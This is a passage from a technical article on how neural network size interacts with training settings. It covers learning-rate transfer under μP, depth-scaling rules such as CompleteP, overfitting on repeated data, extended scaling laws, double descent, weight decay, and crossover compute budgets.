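Tuning the learning rate at each width helps a great deal but may not be enough. *Tensor Programs V* reports that a standard transformer of width 8,192 did worse than a μP network of the same width, even with its best learning rate. This shows that using one learning rate wastes some of a wide network's capacity, but not that the wide network did worse than a narrow one. Pethick and colleagues cite a case where wider networks did do worse than narrower ones. Under standard scaling, the test loss of Mamba models,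 which process text with a running internal state instead of attention, rose beyond a certain width even with the learning rate tuned at each width.

Training can diverge when a large network uses settings copied from a small one. *Tensor Programs V* tuned a translation network with 4 million parameters and used the same settings for a network four times wider, with 40 million. Training diverged under the standard parameterisation. Under μP, the median translation score was 35.33, against 35.00 when the same compute was spent tuning the larger network directly. Training also diverged under the standard parameterisation when BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters, used settings from a 13-million-parameter network. With μP, the copied settings gave a test loss of 1.683, better than the 1.731 from settings another team had already tuned for BERT-large.

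The largest test in that study was a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters, whose settings were tuned on a 40-million-parameter model using 7 per cent as much compute as the main run. It reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with the original settings, and did about as well on tasks as the published 13-billion-parameter model. Besides their settings, the two runs differed in that the rerun used a different form of attention by mistake and the μP run used more precise arithmetic after repeated divergences.

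The problem also appears with other optimisers. Ishikawa and Karakida (2023), in *On the Parameterization of Second-Order Optimization Effective Towards the Infinite Width*, used K-FAC, which rescales each update by an estimate of how the loss surface curves. Under the standard parameterisation, a fully connected network of width 16,384 had lower test accuracy than one of width 512, while under μP accuracy rose steadily with width. Those networks saw only 1,024 examples, so this is not a fresh-data comparison. The same study also widened ResNet-18, an image network, and trained it on a larger set of photographs in 100 classes, with these test accuracies in per cent:

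| Width setting | Standard | μP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.81 | 67.04 |
| 2 | 72.16 | 72.44 |
| 4 (the original network) | 74.38 | 75.26 |
| 8 | 74.96 | 76.94 |
| 16 | 74.26 | 78.26 |

With the last doubling of width, the standard network lost 0.7 points and the μP network gained 1.3. Ishikawa and Karakida set the learning rate a little low to make the effect of width easier to see, so the gap would probably be smaller with a well-tuned rate. The standard network did worse because of the starting size of its output weights and because of damping, a constant that stabilises the curvature estimate. The learning rate was not the cause here, since K-FAC's rescaling already has the effect of μP's layer-by-layer rates.

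### Where the width theory is too pessimistic or too confident

The theory behind μP implies that a standard network becomes unstable as its width n grows unless its learning rate falls at least as fast as 1/n, and that it stops learning features if the rate does fall that fast. In practice, very large standard networks have learned features well. Haas and colleagues found that the best learning rate often fell only about as fast as 1/√n. From width 256 to 4,096, that is a drop by a factor of 4, compared with 16 under 1/n.

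They attribute this to the loss function. Language models train on cross-entropy, the negative log probability of the right token. It turns output scores into probabilities, and the error signal for each score is the gap between the predicted probability and the correct value, which can't exceed 1 however large the scores grow. With squared error, the signal grows with the output, so an overshoot produces an even larger correction at the next step.

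For plain gradient descent with cross-entropy, Haas and colleagues proved that if the learning rate shrinks with width n at a rate between 1/√n and 1/n, the output scores grow without limit as the network widens, while the loss, gradients and activations stay bounded. At 1/√n, the hidden layers learn features at the same pace at every width. If the learning rate shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, the activations also grow without limit. Under squared error, any learning rate that shrinks more slowly than 1/n is unstable. The K-FAC result on 1,024 examples used squared error, so it comes from a setting where wide networks become unstable at smaller learning rates than in language modelling.

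The proof does not establish how fast the learning rate must fall with Adam. Under plain gradient descent, the gradients of the hidden weights shrink as 1/√n, which offsets part of the growing sum, but Adam removes that shrinkage when it rescales the gradients. Haas and colleagues still observed the slower 1/√n fall in transformers too. Kaplan's rule of thumb, which lowered the peak rate 3.7-fold between 1 million and 1 billion parameters, is also closer to 1/√n if width and depth grew together. Width would then have increased tenfold, so a 1/√n fall would lower the rate 3.2-fold and a 1/n fall would lower it 10-fold.

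This is good evidence that a standard network can do well if someone retunes its learning rate at each size, as most large projects do. It doesn't support copying a small network's rate unchanged, because the best rate still falls with width. Combining μP's learning rates with the standard starting values doesn't always solve this, since the best rate still drifted with width on image data.

Experiments don't fully support the claim in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), an overview of the field, that μP and its extensions guarantee consistent improvement with width. In *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates*, Bahl, Bresó-Pla and colleagues (2026) trained networks to calculate the probabilities of particle interactions. μP worked as intended for a plain fully connected network, and the best starting learning rate in short runs was about 0.001 at every size. But when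 they applied the rules by hand to a specialised transformer, training became clearly unstable at large sizes. They suspect the cause is the transformer's unusual parts, a sub-network that chooses a reference frame for each particle and a modified form of attention, so the result does not show that μP fails on an ordinary transformer.

The physics study also shows that μP corrects for width but not for the length of a run. In their main experiments, Bahl and colleagues used a learning rate of about 0.00027, which they had tuned on a small network at their largest training budget. They accepted that this rate was too low for the shorter runs and found that it made results only slightly worse.

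*Tensor Programs V* found that dropout and weight decay settings, which limit overfitting, do not transfer from small networks to larger ones, because their best values depend on the amount of data as well as on the network. For transformers, transfer was reliable only above certain minimums, such as a width of 256 and a run of 5,000 steps. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* reports that, in more recent work, the benefit of transferring settings appears mainly early in training and lasts longer only if weight decay is adjusted as well.

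Researchers have proved only in simple cases that the best learning rate settles to a constant as width grows under μP. *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) credits Hayou with a 2026 proof for networks without any nonlinear step. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) reports that published tests reach 6.7 billion parameters in the original μP work and 10 billion in a 2024 study. The largest language models are far bigger.

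### Deeper networks that trained worse

The best-known case of a larger network training worse involves depth. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), He, Zhang and colleagues trained image networks that simply stacked one layer on another. On a set of small photographs, a 56-layer network had higher training and test error than a 20-layer one. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, a 34-layer network had higher training error than an 18-layer one throughout the run, although it used twice as many operations per image.

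Kaiming He and colleagues argued that a deeper network should not train worse than a shallower one. Copying the trained layers of a shallow network and adding layers that pass their input through unchanged produces a deep network with the same training error. A training method that found the best available solution would therefore never give the deep network a higher training error than the shallow one.

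The usual explanation at the time was vanishing gradients, in which the error signal shrinks towards zero on its way back to the early layers of a deep network. Kaiming He and colleagues thought this unlikely, because their networks used batch normalisation, which rescales activations within each batch, and the gradients they measured had not vanished. They conjectured that deep plain networks converge extremely slowly, but did not explain why.

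Their remedy was the residual connection, which adds the input of a small block of layers to the block's output. If F(x) is what the layers compute, the block passes on F(x) + x. To pass its input through unchanged, a block now only has to push its weights towards zero, which is easier than making several nonlinear layers reproduce their input. The connection adds no parameters and almost no computation. The error rates on ImageNet, in per cent, were:

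| Layers | Plain network | Residual network |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94 | 27.88 |
| 34 | 28.54 | 25.03 |

Residual connections made almost no difference at 18 layers. Going from 18 to 34 layers raised the error by 0.6 points without them and lowered it by nearly 3 points with them. Nearly all current language models use these connections.

Residual connections reduce this problem but don't remove it. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) compared simplified networks of 32 and 44 layers, with ten random starts for each. Adding the 12 layers multiplied the training loss by about 3.5 without residual connections and by about 1.5 with them. The 44-layer network without residual connections also needed a learning rate ten times lower than the others because it would not train at higher ones.

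That last detail suggests that wrong settings partly explain why deeper plain networks train worse. In theory, the stable learning rate for the first step falls with depth L as L^(−3/2) in fully connected networks without residual connections. Going from 20 layers to 56 would then require a rate about 4.7 times lower. The exact factor may not apply to He's networks, which were convolutional and normalised, but at least on ImageNet they all started from the same rate of 0.1.

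### Rules for scaling depth

A residual network adds up the outputs of its L blocks, which creates the same problem for depth as for width. At the start, the blocks' outputs are random and independent, so their sum grows as √L. Once training begins, the outputs change in similar directions, so the sum of the changes grows as L. To keep the total change constant under Adam, each block's output multiplier times the learning rate of its weights has to fall as 1/L.

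Yang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tensor Programs VI*, split the reduction evenly, with a factor of 1/√L on each. CompleteP, a later rule, puts all of it on the block's output. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, compared both with the standard parameterisation and with μP, which ignore depth. When depth grows from 2 layers to 128, the rules make these changes:

| Rule | Factor on each block's output | Factor on the blocks' learning rate |
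|---|---|---|
| Standard or μP | 1 | 1 |
| Even split (*Tensor Programs VI*) | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| CompleteP | 1/64 | 1 |

Yang and colleagues showed that the even split is the best rule of this kind when every block contains a single layer. Any stronger reduction of the outputs makes neighbouring layers compute nearly the same thing, which wastes the extra depth. But transformer blocks contain two or more layers, and they argued that no such rule can work fully for these blocks. In their transformer tests, the best settings kept shifting as depth grew.

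Dey and colleagues trained transformers of 2 to 128 layers on the same 300 million tokens, using the settings that were best at 2 layers. The loss improved consistently with depth under CompleteP, but not under the standard parameterisation, μP or the even split, even though the deeper networks had far more parameters. They think the even split falls short because it leaves the layers inside each block too close to lazy training, where the layers change so little that the block responds almost linearly to the changes.

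The networks were much less sensitive to the settings when each was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla ratio. At the study's base width of 256, a 128-layer transformer has about 100 million parameters outside its embeddings, so 300 million tokens gives it only 3 per parameter, compared with about 190 for a 2-layer one. Copying a small network's settings may therefore do the most harm in large networks that have little training text per parameter. The two tests also differed in batch size and weight decay, so the amount of text may not be the whole reason.

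With 20 tokens per parameter, CompleteP still gave the lowest losses. For networks with 1.9 billion parameters, it saved 12 per cent of the compute that μP needed for the same loss when each used its best ratio of width to depth. At 179 layers, it saved 34 per cent. Kaplan and colleagues had found networks about 100 times as wide as they are deep to be the most efficient, but they used the standard parameterisation, which puts deep networks at a disadvantage. Under CompleteP, networks only 10 times as wide as deep stayed close to the best.

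Depth remains less settled than width. *Tensor Programs V* found that settings transfer across depth in some transformers and not in others, depending on where they normalise their activations. In 2026, Bahl and colleagues still saw no general consensus on how to extend μP to depth. CompleteP has the better evidence for transformers, but its published scaling tests stop at 1.9 billion parameters.

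### Larger networks train faster if they keep learning features

With these problems corrected, a larger network should do better after the same number of steps. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024) state in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* that wider networks tend to train faster provided that feature learning stays constant across sizes, as it does under μP. If each training example is used only once, wider networks also reach a lower test loss after the same number of steps.

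They support this with a model simple enough to solve exactly. Like the model of Zou and colleagues, it treats a task as a ranked list of components, and the loss above the floor comes from the components the network has not learned. The network learns component k after a time proportional to k^b, and a network of size N can learn only roughly the first N components. If the importance of component k falls as k^(−a), the loss falls as t^(−(a−1)/b) while training time t is the limit, and as N^(−(a−1)) once network size is the limit.

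In one simulated case, with a = 1.5 and b = 1.25, these exponents are 0.4 for time and 0.5 for size. Early in training, the loss of a finite network differs from that of an infinitely large one by an amount proportional to 1/N, so networks of different sizes have similar losses. The gap between them widens as training continues. With fresh data, only training time, network size and the noise of small batches can limit learning in this model.

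In this model, an oversized network still does worse than one of the best size at equal compute. Compute C is proportional to network size N times training time t, and with these exponents the best size grows as C^0.44 and the best training time as C^0.56. This split is close to Chinchilla's, with slightly more of the extra compute going to training time.

The solvable network has fixed random features, so it can't show what happens when feature learning fails. The condition about feature learning comes from experiments on real networks, and Bordelon and colleagues trained some to show how much it matters. On an image task, a network restricted to lazy training improved only as about C^−0.05, while networks that learned features improved considerably faster. A wide network whose learning rate is too low for its embeddings loses part of that advantage.

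In transformer experiments, loss fell steadily as width increased when the networks trained on 100 million tokens of text, each used once. When they trained on only 5 million tokens and reused them, the wider networks did not always do better.

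## When is a larger network overfitting and not undertrained?

When training repeats the same text, a larger network can do worse than a smaller one even with enough steps and a well-chosen learning rate. On the first pass, the network lowers its loss mostly by learning general patterns that also occur in other text. On later passes, it can also lower its training loss by memorizing details of particular passages, which doesn't help on new text. A larger network can store more of these details, so it starts to overfit after fewer passes. A much smaller network lacks the capacity to learn the general patterns, so a medium-sized network can do better than both.

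### Training loss separates the two causes

A larger network is overfitting when it does better than the smaller one on the training data but worse on new data. If it does worse on both, as the 56-layer image network of Kaiming He and colleagues did compared with their 20-layer one, it is limited by optimisation.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports the overfitting pattern in language models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When each network made four passes over the same 200 million tokens, training loss fell steadily with size while the loss on held-out text rose. The pattern was unclear when each network made the number of passes that suited it best, which was eight for the two smaller networks and four for the two larger. Training loss then varied erratically with size, probably because fewer passes leave a higher training loss.

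The comparison needs repeated data, because on a single pass the recorded training loss is already a measure of the loss on new text.

### What a repeated token is worth

Training a network on the same text for a few passes, or epochs, does little harm. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained about 400 networks of 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 epochs. An 8.7-billion-parameter network trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than one trained for a single epoch on 178 billion different tokens.

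To predict the loss from repeated text, they replaced the token count in the Chinchilla law with a smaller, effective one. For U unique tokens and R epochs, it is

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−(R−1)/R*))

Their fit put R* at about 15. At that value, four epochs count as 3.7 epochs of fresh text, 16 epochs count as about 10.5, and no number of epochs counts as more than 16. They discounted parameters beyond the best size for the unique text in the same way, and found that excess parameters lose value faster than repeated tokens do. At fixed compute, the formula therefore gives a smaller network and more passes than the Chinchilla law does. They tested this with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10²¹ operations. The smaller network had 27 per cent fewer parameters than the Chinchilla one and reached a lower loss.

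In this formula, extra parameters and epochs can stop helping but can never raise the loss, although in the experiments they eventually did. With 100 million unique tokens, the Chinchilla law recommends about 7 million parameters for a single epoch. The loss was lowest at 20 to 60 times as many parameters and epochs, and it rose beyond that. Muennighoff's team left this rise out of the formula because they expected suitable regularisation (any technique that limits overfitting) to prevent it. They also noted that in Kaplan's experiments too many parameters could raise the loss even with early stopping, contrary to the Kaplan team's expectation.

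Chai and Xiong measured the harm directly. For each repeated run, they trained the same network once on an equal number of fresh tokens and compared the losses. Across networks of 23 to 361 million parameters, the extra loss from repetition, in bits per byte of text, was close to

0.0203 × z^1.07, where z = (R − 1) × N/U

Here N includes the vocabulary table. Suppose two networks, one with 50 million parameters and one with 400 million, make eight passes over 500 million tokens. Repetition adds about 0.014 bits per byte to the smaller network's loss and about 0.13 to the larger one's. The larger network does worse only if its extra capacity lowers its loss by less than the difference, about 0.11 bits per byte.

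With U fixed, z grows with network size, which is why larger networks did best with fewer epochs in Chai and Xiong's separate test on a fixed body of text. If the text grows in proportion to the network, N/U stays the same and the best number of epochs hardly changes. Two studies can therefore disagree about whether larger networks tolerate less repetition and both be right, if one held U fixed and the other held N/U fixed.

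Chai and Xiong found that repeated tokens lose value much sooner than Muennighoff's formula implies. In their runs at 20 training tokens per parameter, repeated tokens were worth half as much as fresh ones, on average, after about five epochs, while the formula predicts about 25. About a quarter of the repeated runs that they could compare with a single pass over the same text ended worse than the single pass, which the formula cannot represent. Kim and colleagues point out that Muennighoff's team removed most of the overfitting runs before fitting the formula, which may explain part of the gap. Chai and Xiong also used different text and training recipes from Muennighoff's team.

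### A scaling law with an overfitting term

*Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) adds overfitting to the Chinchilla form:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h)

h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^γ/D^δ

In this law, D is the number of unique training examples, and T is the total number of examples the network sees, including repeats. T therefore corresponds to D in the Chinchilla law.

L₀ is the loss of a network that has learned nothing and gives every possible answer the same probability. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it is the natural logarithm of 32,000, or 10.37. The quantity h measures how far the network falls short of the lowest possible loss, E. When h is zero, the loss is E, and as h grows, the loss approaches L₀ but never passes it.

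Each term of h stands for one way of falling short:

- The undercapacity term, a/N^α, shrinks as the network grows.
- The undertraining term, b/T^β, shrinks as the network sees more examples, whether new or repeated.
- The overfitting term, c × N^γ/D^δ, grows with the network and shrinks with the amount of unique data. More passes do not change it.

When h is small and the overfitting term is negligible, the formula reduces to the Chinchilla law, with A = (L₀ − E) × a and B = (L₀ − E) × b.

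Here, L is the lowest loss on held-out data at any point in training. A network that trains past that point can end with a higher loss than the law predicts.

The constants that *Practical Scaling Laws* fitted to Muennighoff's runs show how repetition changes the ranking. The table compares 40 passes over 100 million tokens with one pass over 4 billion fresh tokens. T is 4 billion in both cases, so the undertraining term is 0.04 throughout.

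| Parameters | Undercapacity term | Overfitting term, repeated text | Loss, repeated text | Overfitting term, fresh text | Loss, fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.40 | 0.01 | 4.82 | 0.0004 | 4.78 |
| 100 million | 0.16 | 0.06 | 3.92 | 0.002 | 3.61 |
| 1 billion | 0.07 | 0.35 | 4.86 | 0.015 | 3.08 |

The medium network does best on repeated text, but the largest network has the lowest loss on fresh text. The fit's typical error on these runs is about 13 per cent, so the pattern is more reliable than the individual losses.

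### The largest useful size

With unlimited compute, the undertraining term vanishes, and only the undercapacity and overfitting terms remain. One falls with N and the other rises, so the loss has a minimum. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

N* = (α × a × D^δ / (γ × c))^(1/(α+γ))

Adding parameters lowers the best achievable loss up to N* and raises it beyond that, however long the network trains. With the constants fitted to Muennighoff's runs, N* is about 130 million parameters for 100 million unique tokens. That is near the lower end of the range where those runs did best, roughly 140 to 420 million, but this checks the fit and is not an independent test. Ten times as much unique text raises N* about fivefold.

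The undertraining term does not contain N. If two networks see the same number of examples T and unique data are abundant, the overfitting term is negligible and only a/N^α differs. This law, like the Chinchilla law, therefore predicts a lower loss for the larger network. A larger network is undertrained only when its size reduces T, as it does when compute is fixed and T = C/(6N). The law has no term for a badly chosen learning rate. *Practical Scaling Laws* treats the training recipe as fixed within each fit, and the fitted constants absorb its effects.

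Abundant unique data is a stronger condition than a single pass. In a single pass D equals T, and the overfitting term is small but not zero, so a sufficiently large network would still do worse than a smaller one on fresh text. *Practical Scaling Laws* justifies this by arguing that large networks memorise some passages on first sight, which may use capacity that could have gone to general patterns.

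The fits disagree widely about when this would matter. For 15.8 billion fresh tokens, N* is about 5 billion parameters with the constants from Muennighoff's runs and about 800 billion with those from the Chinchilla runs. In the Chinchilla fit, γ is 0.013, with an uncertainty range from 0 to 2.5. Neither set of runs is good evidence that larger networks overfit on fresh text, because the Chinchilla runs all made a single pass and so cannot separate undertraining from overfitting, and most of Muennighoff's runs repeated their data.

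A good single-pass fit can also support the wrong explanation. If the large networks in a study had badly copied settings, their loss would rise with size, and the formula could fit that rise only through its overfitting term.

### How well the extended law predicts

*Practical Scaling Laws* tested the formula in four kinds of task, with networks trained from scratch for each:

- **Handwritten digits (MNIST).** Fully connected networks of 13,000 to 74 million parameters learned to recognise digits from 10 to 60,000 images.
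- **Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100).** Residual networks of 84,000 to 7.5 million parameters trained on 500 to 50,000 photographs.
- **Fluid flow (Darcy).** Fourier neural operators, networks designed for physical equations, predicted the pressure of a fluid in a porous material. They had about 90,000 to 3.2 million parameters and 10 to 9,000 examples.
- **Simple children's stories (TinyStories).** Transformers of 344,000 to 28.8 million parameters trained on 10,000 to 500 million tokens.

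Even with all 60,000 images, the digit networks reached their best held-out loss at about 250,000 parameters, far below the 74 million of the largest network.

The formula was then refitted without the most expensive tenth or so of the runs and used to predict them. A second test did the same for the runs with the most unique data. The errors below are typical errors in the logarithm of the loss, so 0.10 means roughly 10 per cent:

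| Runs | Costliest runs: Chinchilla form | Costliest runs: extended law | Most data: Chinchilla form | Most data: extended law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.331 | 0.127 | 0.124 | 0.137 |
| Photographs | 0.156 | 0.083 | 0.179 | 0.078 |
| Fluid flow | 0.322 | 0.169 | 0.385 | 0.171 |
| Stories | 0.167 | 0.183 | 0.063 | 0.056 |
| Hoffmann's language models | 0.023 | 0.008 | 0.027 | 0.008 |
| Muennighoff's language models | 0.093 | 0.060 | 0.109 | 0.046 |

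Across these and three more published sets of language models, the extended law had the lowest error of six formulas in 16 of 18 tests. The Chinchilla form had a lower error than the extended law in the other two, which covered the story runs that used the most compute and the digit runs with the most data. The extended law has eight fitted constants and the Chinchilla form has five, so the extended law can more easily fit known runs closely, but this does not guarantee good predictions of new ones.

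The overfitting term matters most when training repeats its data many times. Without it, the error rose from 0.127 to 0.867 on the digit runs that used the most compute, and from 0.083 to 0.609 on the photograph runs that used the most compute.

Even so, size had a weak effect on overfitting in these four tasks. The fitted γ was 0.11 for digits and photographs, 0.03 for stories and zero for fluid flow, so making a network ten times larger raised the overfitting term by at most about 30 per cent. In Muennighoff's runs, the same change raised it about sixfold. One possible reason is that Muennighoff's team deliberately trained without early stopping, so their losses include the increase from training past the best point.

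### Double descent and the moving peak

Older work on image networks and simple models found that as size grows, test error first falls, then rises to a peak, then falls again. This pattern is called double descent. Belkin and colleagues made it widely known in 2018 and 2019, but *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it to Opper's work about three decades before that. The paper also shows double descent in linear models and in an 18-layer residual network.

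Test error peaks where networks are just able to fit the training set, as *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) explains. A network of that size has few ways to fit every example, including mislabelled ones, and the solution tends to do badly on new data. A much larger network has many ways to fit the same examples, and training usually finds one that does better on new data.

Nakkiran and colleagues demonstrated the effect in modern deep networks in 2019. They related the peak to effective capacity, which depends on the training procedure as well as the number of parameters. Test error can therefore rise and then fall again as either network size or training time increases. In one of their experiments, described in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024), they trained 18-layer networks for up to 4,000 epochs on small photographs, with 15 per cent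 of the labels deliberately wrong.

Longer training lets smaller networks fit the training set, so the peak in test error moves towards smaller sizes. The larger of two networks may do worse after a short run because it is at the peak, but do better after a longer run, when the peak has moved to the smaller network. The ranking at one budget may therefore not hold at another, and test error that rises with size may fall again at larger sizes that nobody tested.

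This history is a poor guide to current language models. The peak is most prominent with mislabelled data and weaker with early stopping, according to *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021). *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that such ordinary training practices may explain why the peak generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models, including those of Kaplan and Hoffmann. The extended law also omits the peak, and its tests showed none, probably because they used the best loss reached during training and the sizes tested were too far apart to reveal a narrow peak.

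### Stronger weight decay makes size pay again

Kim and colleagues tested whether the harm from extra parameters is inevitable. They trained networks on only 200 million unique tokens of web text, with no limit on compute. With the usual settings, they chose the best learning rate and number of epochs for each size. Going from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and the 1.4-billion-parameter network did worse than the 600-million one.

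They had kept weight decay at the customary 0.1. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, so the network retains mainly what the training data keep reinforcing. When Kim's team tuned it together with the other two settings, the best values were:

| Parameters | Learning rate | Epochs | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.003 | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 0.003 | 16 | 1.6 |
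| 600 million | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 |

For the two largest networks, the best weight decay was about 30 times the usual value. With these settings, the loss fell steadily with size, closely following

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

with N in billions. The fitted curve gives about 3.6 at 300 million parameters and 3.47 at 1.4 billion, while the best loss with the usual weight decay was 3.75. The result agrees with theory for simpler regression problems, in which the best amount of regularisation removes the double-descent peak and makes the loss fall steadily with size.

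The best strength of weight decay depended on the size of the network. When Kim's team copied 0.8, the best value at 150 million parameters, to the larger networks, the loss no longer fell steadily with size, even though they retuned the learning rate and the number of epochs. When they copied the number of epochs instead, the improvement levelled off much sooner. The previous section described the same problem with copied settings, but here the copied setting controls overfitting.

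Strong weight decay also makes the loss fall more slowly at first and then drop quickly near the end of a run, so anyone who compares networks midway could reject the setting that would end up performing best.

The reversal that Kim's team removed was small. At all four amounts of text they tried, from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, the 600-million-parameter network beat the 1.4-billion one by about 0.02 or less. Repeated runs of a 300-million-parameter network varied with a standard deviation of about 0.008, so a single comparison would be weak evidence, but four in the same direction are harder to dismiss. The larger network also had only 16 layers while the smaller one had 24, which Kim's team noticed late in the project, and this lack of depth may have contributed to its worse results. Stronger weight decay restored the larger network's advantage without a change of shape, which makes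 overfitting the more likely main cause.

The claim that larger is always better with the right weight decay is based on four model sizes, and the fitted curve has three constants, so it cannot show whether the loss would keep falling at 10 billion parameters. The experiments also used little text by current standards, and weight decay did not help in continued training of an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical text.

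A single large network was also not the best use of the compute. Kim's team trained several 300-million-parameter networks separately and averaged their predictions. Three of them together, with 900 million parameters in total, had a loss below 3.43, the minimum the fitted curve predicts for a single network of any size. The team then used eight such networks to generate new text and trained one 300-million-parameter network on a mixture of that text and the original. Its loss was 3.36, also below the minimum. A small network can therefore beat a much larger, well-regularised one trained on the same human-written text, but only because other networks supplied it with extra training data.

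The largest useful network size depends on the training recipe as well as the data, so these results make it hard to blame size alone when a larger network overfits. With 500 million unique tokens, Chai and Xiong's fitted law gives the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and about five epochs. With only 200 million tokens, Kim's networks kept improving up to 600 million parameters under the usual weight decay and up to at least 1.4 billion under the tuned one. A fitted N* is the largest useful size for one recipe, and a different weight decay may move it severalfold. Before concluding that a network is too large for its data, an engineer should retune the weight decay and the number of epochs at that size.

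## What have scaling studies measured as the training budget grows?

Whether a small or a large network does better at one training budget is a poor guide to which does better at another, so the most useful experiments vary both size and budget. Researchers have done this for language models, weather forecasts, other time series and quantum physics. Larger networks usually improve relative to smaller ones as the budget grows, but at widely varying rates. In several experiments, the largest networks stopped improving for reasons other than a lack of compute.

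### A language-model screen with 613 runs

Chavarro Polania trained small transformers for fixed amounts of time, from two minutes to 24 hours, in 613 runs. All but 44 runs used the same Nvidia A100 processor. Chavarro Polania measured each run's final loss on held-out text, in bits per byte.

The screening stage varied five settings, each with a low and a high value: the number of layers (6 or 8), the ratio of width to depth (48 or 72), the learning rate of the weight matrices (0.03 or 0.05), the batch size (262,144 or 524,288 tokens), and the share of the run spent lowering the learning rate (a quarter or a half). That makes 32 combinations. Chavarro Polania trained 16 of them, chosen so that no joint effect of two or three settings could pass for the effect of a single one. The effect of a setting is the average loss of the eight combinations with its high value minus the average of the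 eight with its low value:

| Change | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers instead of 6 | +0.111 | +0.057 | +0.018 |
| Width ratio of 72 instead of 48 | +0.111 | +0.044 | +0.006 |
| Batch of 524,288 tokens instead of 262,144 | +0.185 | +0.082 | +0.035 |
| Learning rate of 0.05 instead of 0.03 | −0.060 | −0.017 | −0.005 |

As the time limit grew fivefold, the penalty for extra layers fell to about a sixth of its original size, and the penalty for the higher width ratio fell to about a twentieth.

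The two-minute column comes from a pilot with a single random seed, but Chavarro Polania ran every combination with five seeds for the five- and ten-minute columns. The 95 per cent interval at ten minutes is 0.014 to 0.022 for depth and 0.002 to 0.010 for the width ratio, so even these small penalties are probably real. The pilot also showed a penalty of 0.045 for the longer decay, but the repeated runs showed none, so there is reason to distrust the pilot's smaller effects.

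Doubling the batch hurt more than adding layers at every time limit. At the speed Liu measured for a 50-million-parameter network, a two-minute run fits fewer than 200 steps with the smaller batch and fewer than 100 with the larger. In a follow-up of 64 runs that fixed the batch size, the penalty for adding layers was 0.023 at five minutes and 0.008 at ten, less than half the figures in the table. If the fixed batch was the smaller one, as seems likely, much of the apparent penalty for size came from taking too few steps.

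Width did not grow in proportion to the ratio, because the software multiplies the ratio by the number of layers and rounds the result up to a multiple of 128. The two ratios give widths of 384 and 512 with 6 layers, and 384 and 640 with 8 layers. Raising the ratio by half therefore widened the networks by a third or by two thirds. At the higher ratio, adding layers also widened the networks, so some of the measured depth penalty comes from width.

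A separate test with five seeds used a width-to-depth ratio of 64, so the 6-layer network had a width of 384 and the 8-layer network had a width of 512. The larger network's loss was 0.117 higher after two minutes and 0.019 higher after five. After ten minutes the two losses were level.

For longer runs, Chavarro Polania kept an 8-layer network with that ratio and 50.3 million parameters. One of its rivals was a 6-layer network of 39.8 million parameters, the best that a step-by-step search had found at ten minutes. Their losses on the A100 were:

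| Time limit | 8 layers, 50.3 million parameters | 6 layers, 39.8 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1.096 | 1.090 |
| 60 minutes | 0.975 | 0.982 |
| 12 hours | 0.926 | 0.941 |
| 24 hours | 0.923 | 0.939 |

The larger network started slightly behind, but at 60 minutes all four of its runs beat all four of the smaller network's. Because the 60-minute winner was also the larger network, Chavarro Polania cautions that the result cannot separate the effect of the search procedure from that of the extra capacity. Capacity seems the likelier cause, since the gap doubled by 12 hours. The two networks may also have had different learning rates or batch sizes, so the comparison may not be purely one of size.

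The crossover came earlier on another machine. On an Nvidia L40S running Linux, the 8-layer network was already ahead at ten minutes, even though losses were higher than on the A100 at the same time limit. The higher losses suggest that the L40S processed less text, which should have favoured the smaller networks, so the cause of the earlier crossover is unclear.

### The crossover budget

A larger network has a crossover budget with a smaller one because larger networks usually learn more from each token but cost more per token. The refitted Chinchilla law gives the following amounts of text for two networks to reach the same loss:

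| Loss to reach | Tokens, 1 billion parameters | Tokens, 10 billion parameters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.80 | 4.3 billion | 2.0 billion | 2 |
| 2.60 | 12 billion | 4.3 billion | 3 |
| 2.40 | 69 billion | 12 billion | 6 |
| 2.32 | 230 billion | 22 billion | 10 |
| 2.25 | 1.4 trillion | 41 billion | 33 |
| 2.17 | never | 107 billion | – |

The larger network needs fewer tokens to reach every loss in the table, but each token takes ten times as much compute. It therefore uses less compute overall only when the smaller network needs more than ten times as many tokens, which happens below a loss of about 2.32. The smaller network falls behind because its capacity term does not shrink with more text, so its loss cannot go below about 2.174.

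To find the crossover budget, take a network of N parameters and another r times as large. At equal compute they have the same loss when the larger network's gain in capacity equals its loss from having less text:

(A/N^α) × (1 − r^(−α)) = B × (6N/C)^β × (r^β − 1)

Solving for C gives

C = 6 × N^(1+α/β) × [(B/A) × (r^β − 1)/(1 − r^(−α))]^(1/β)

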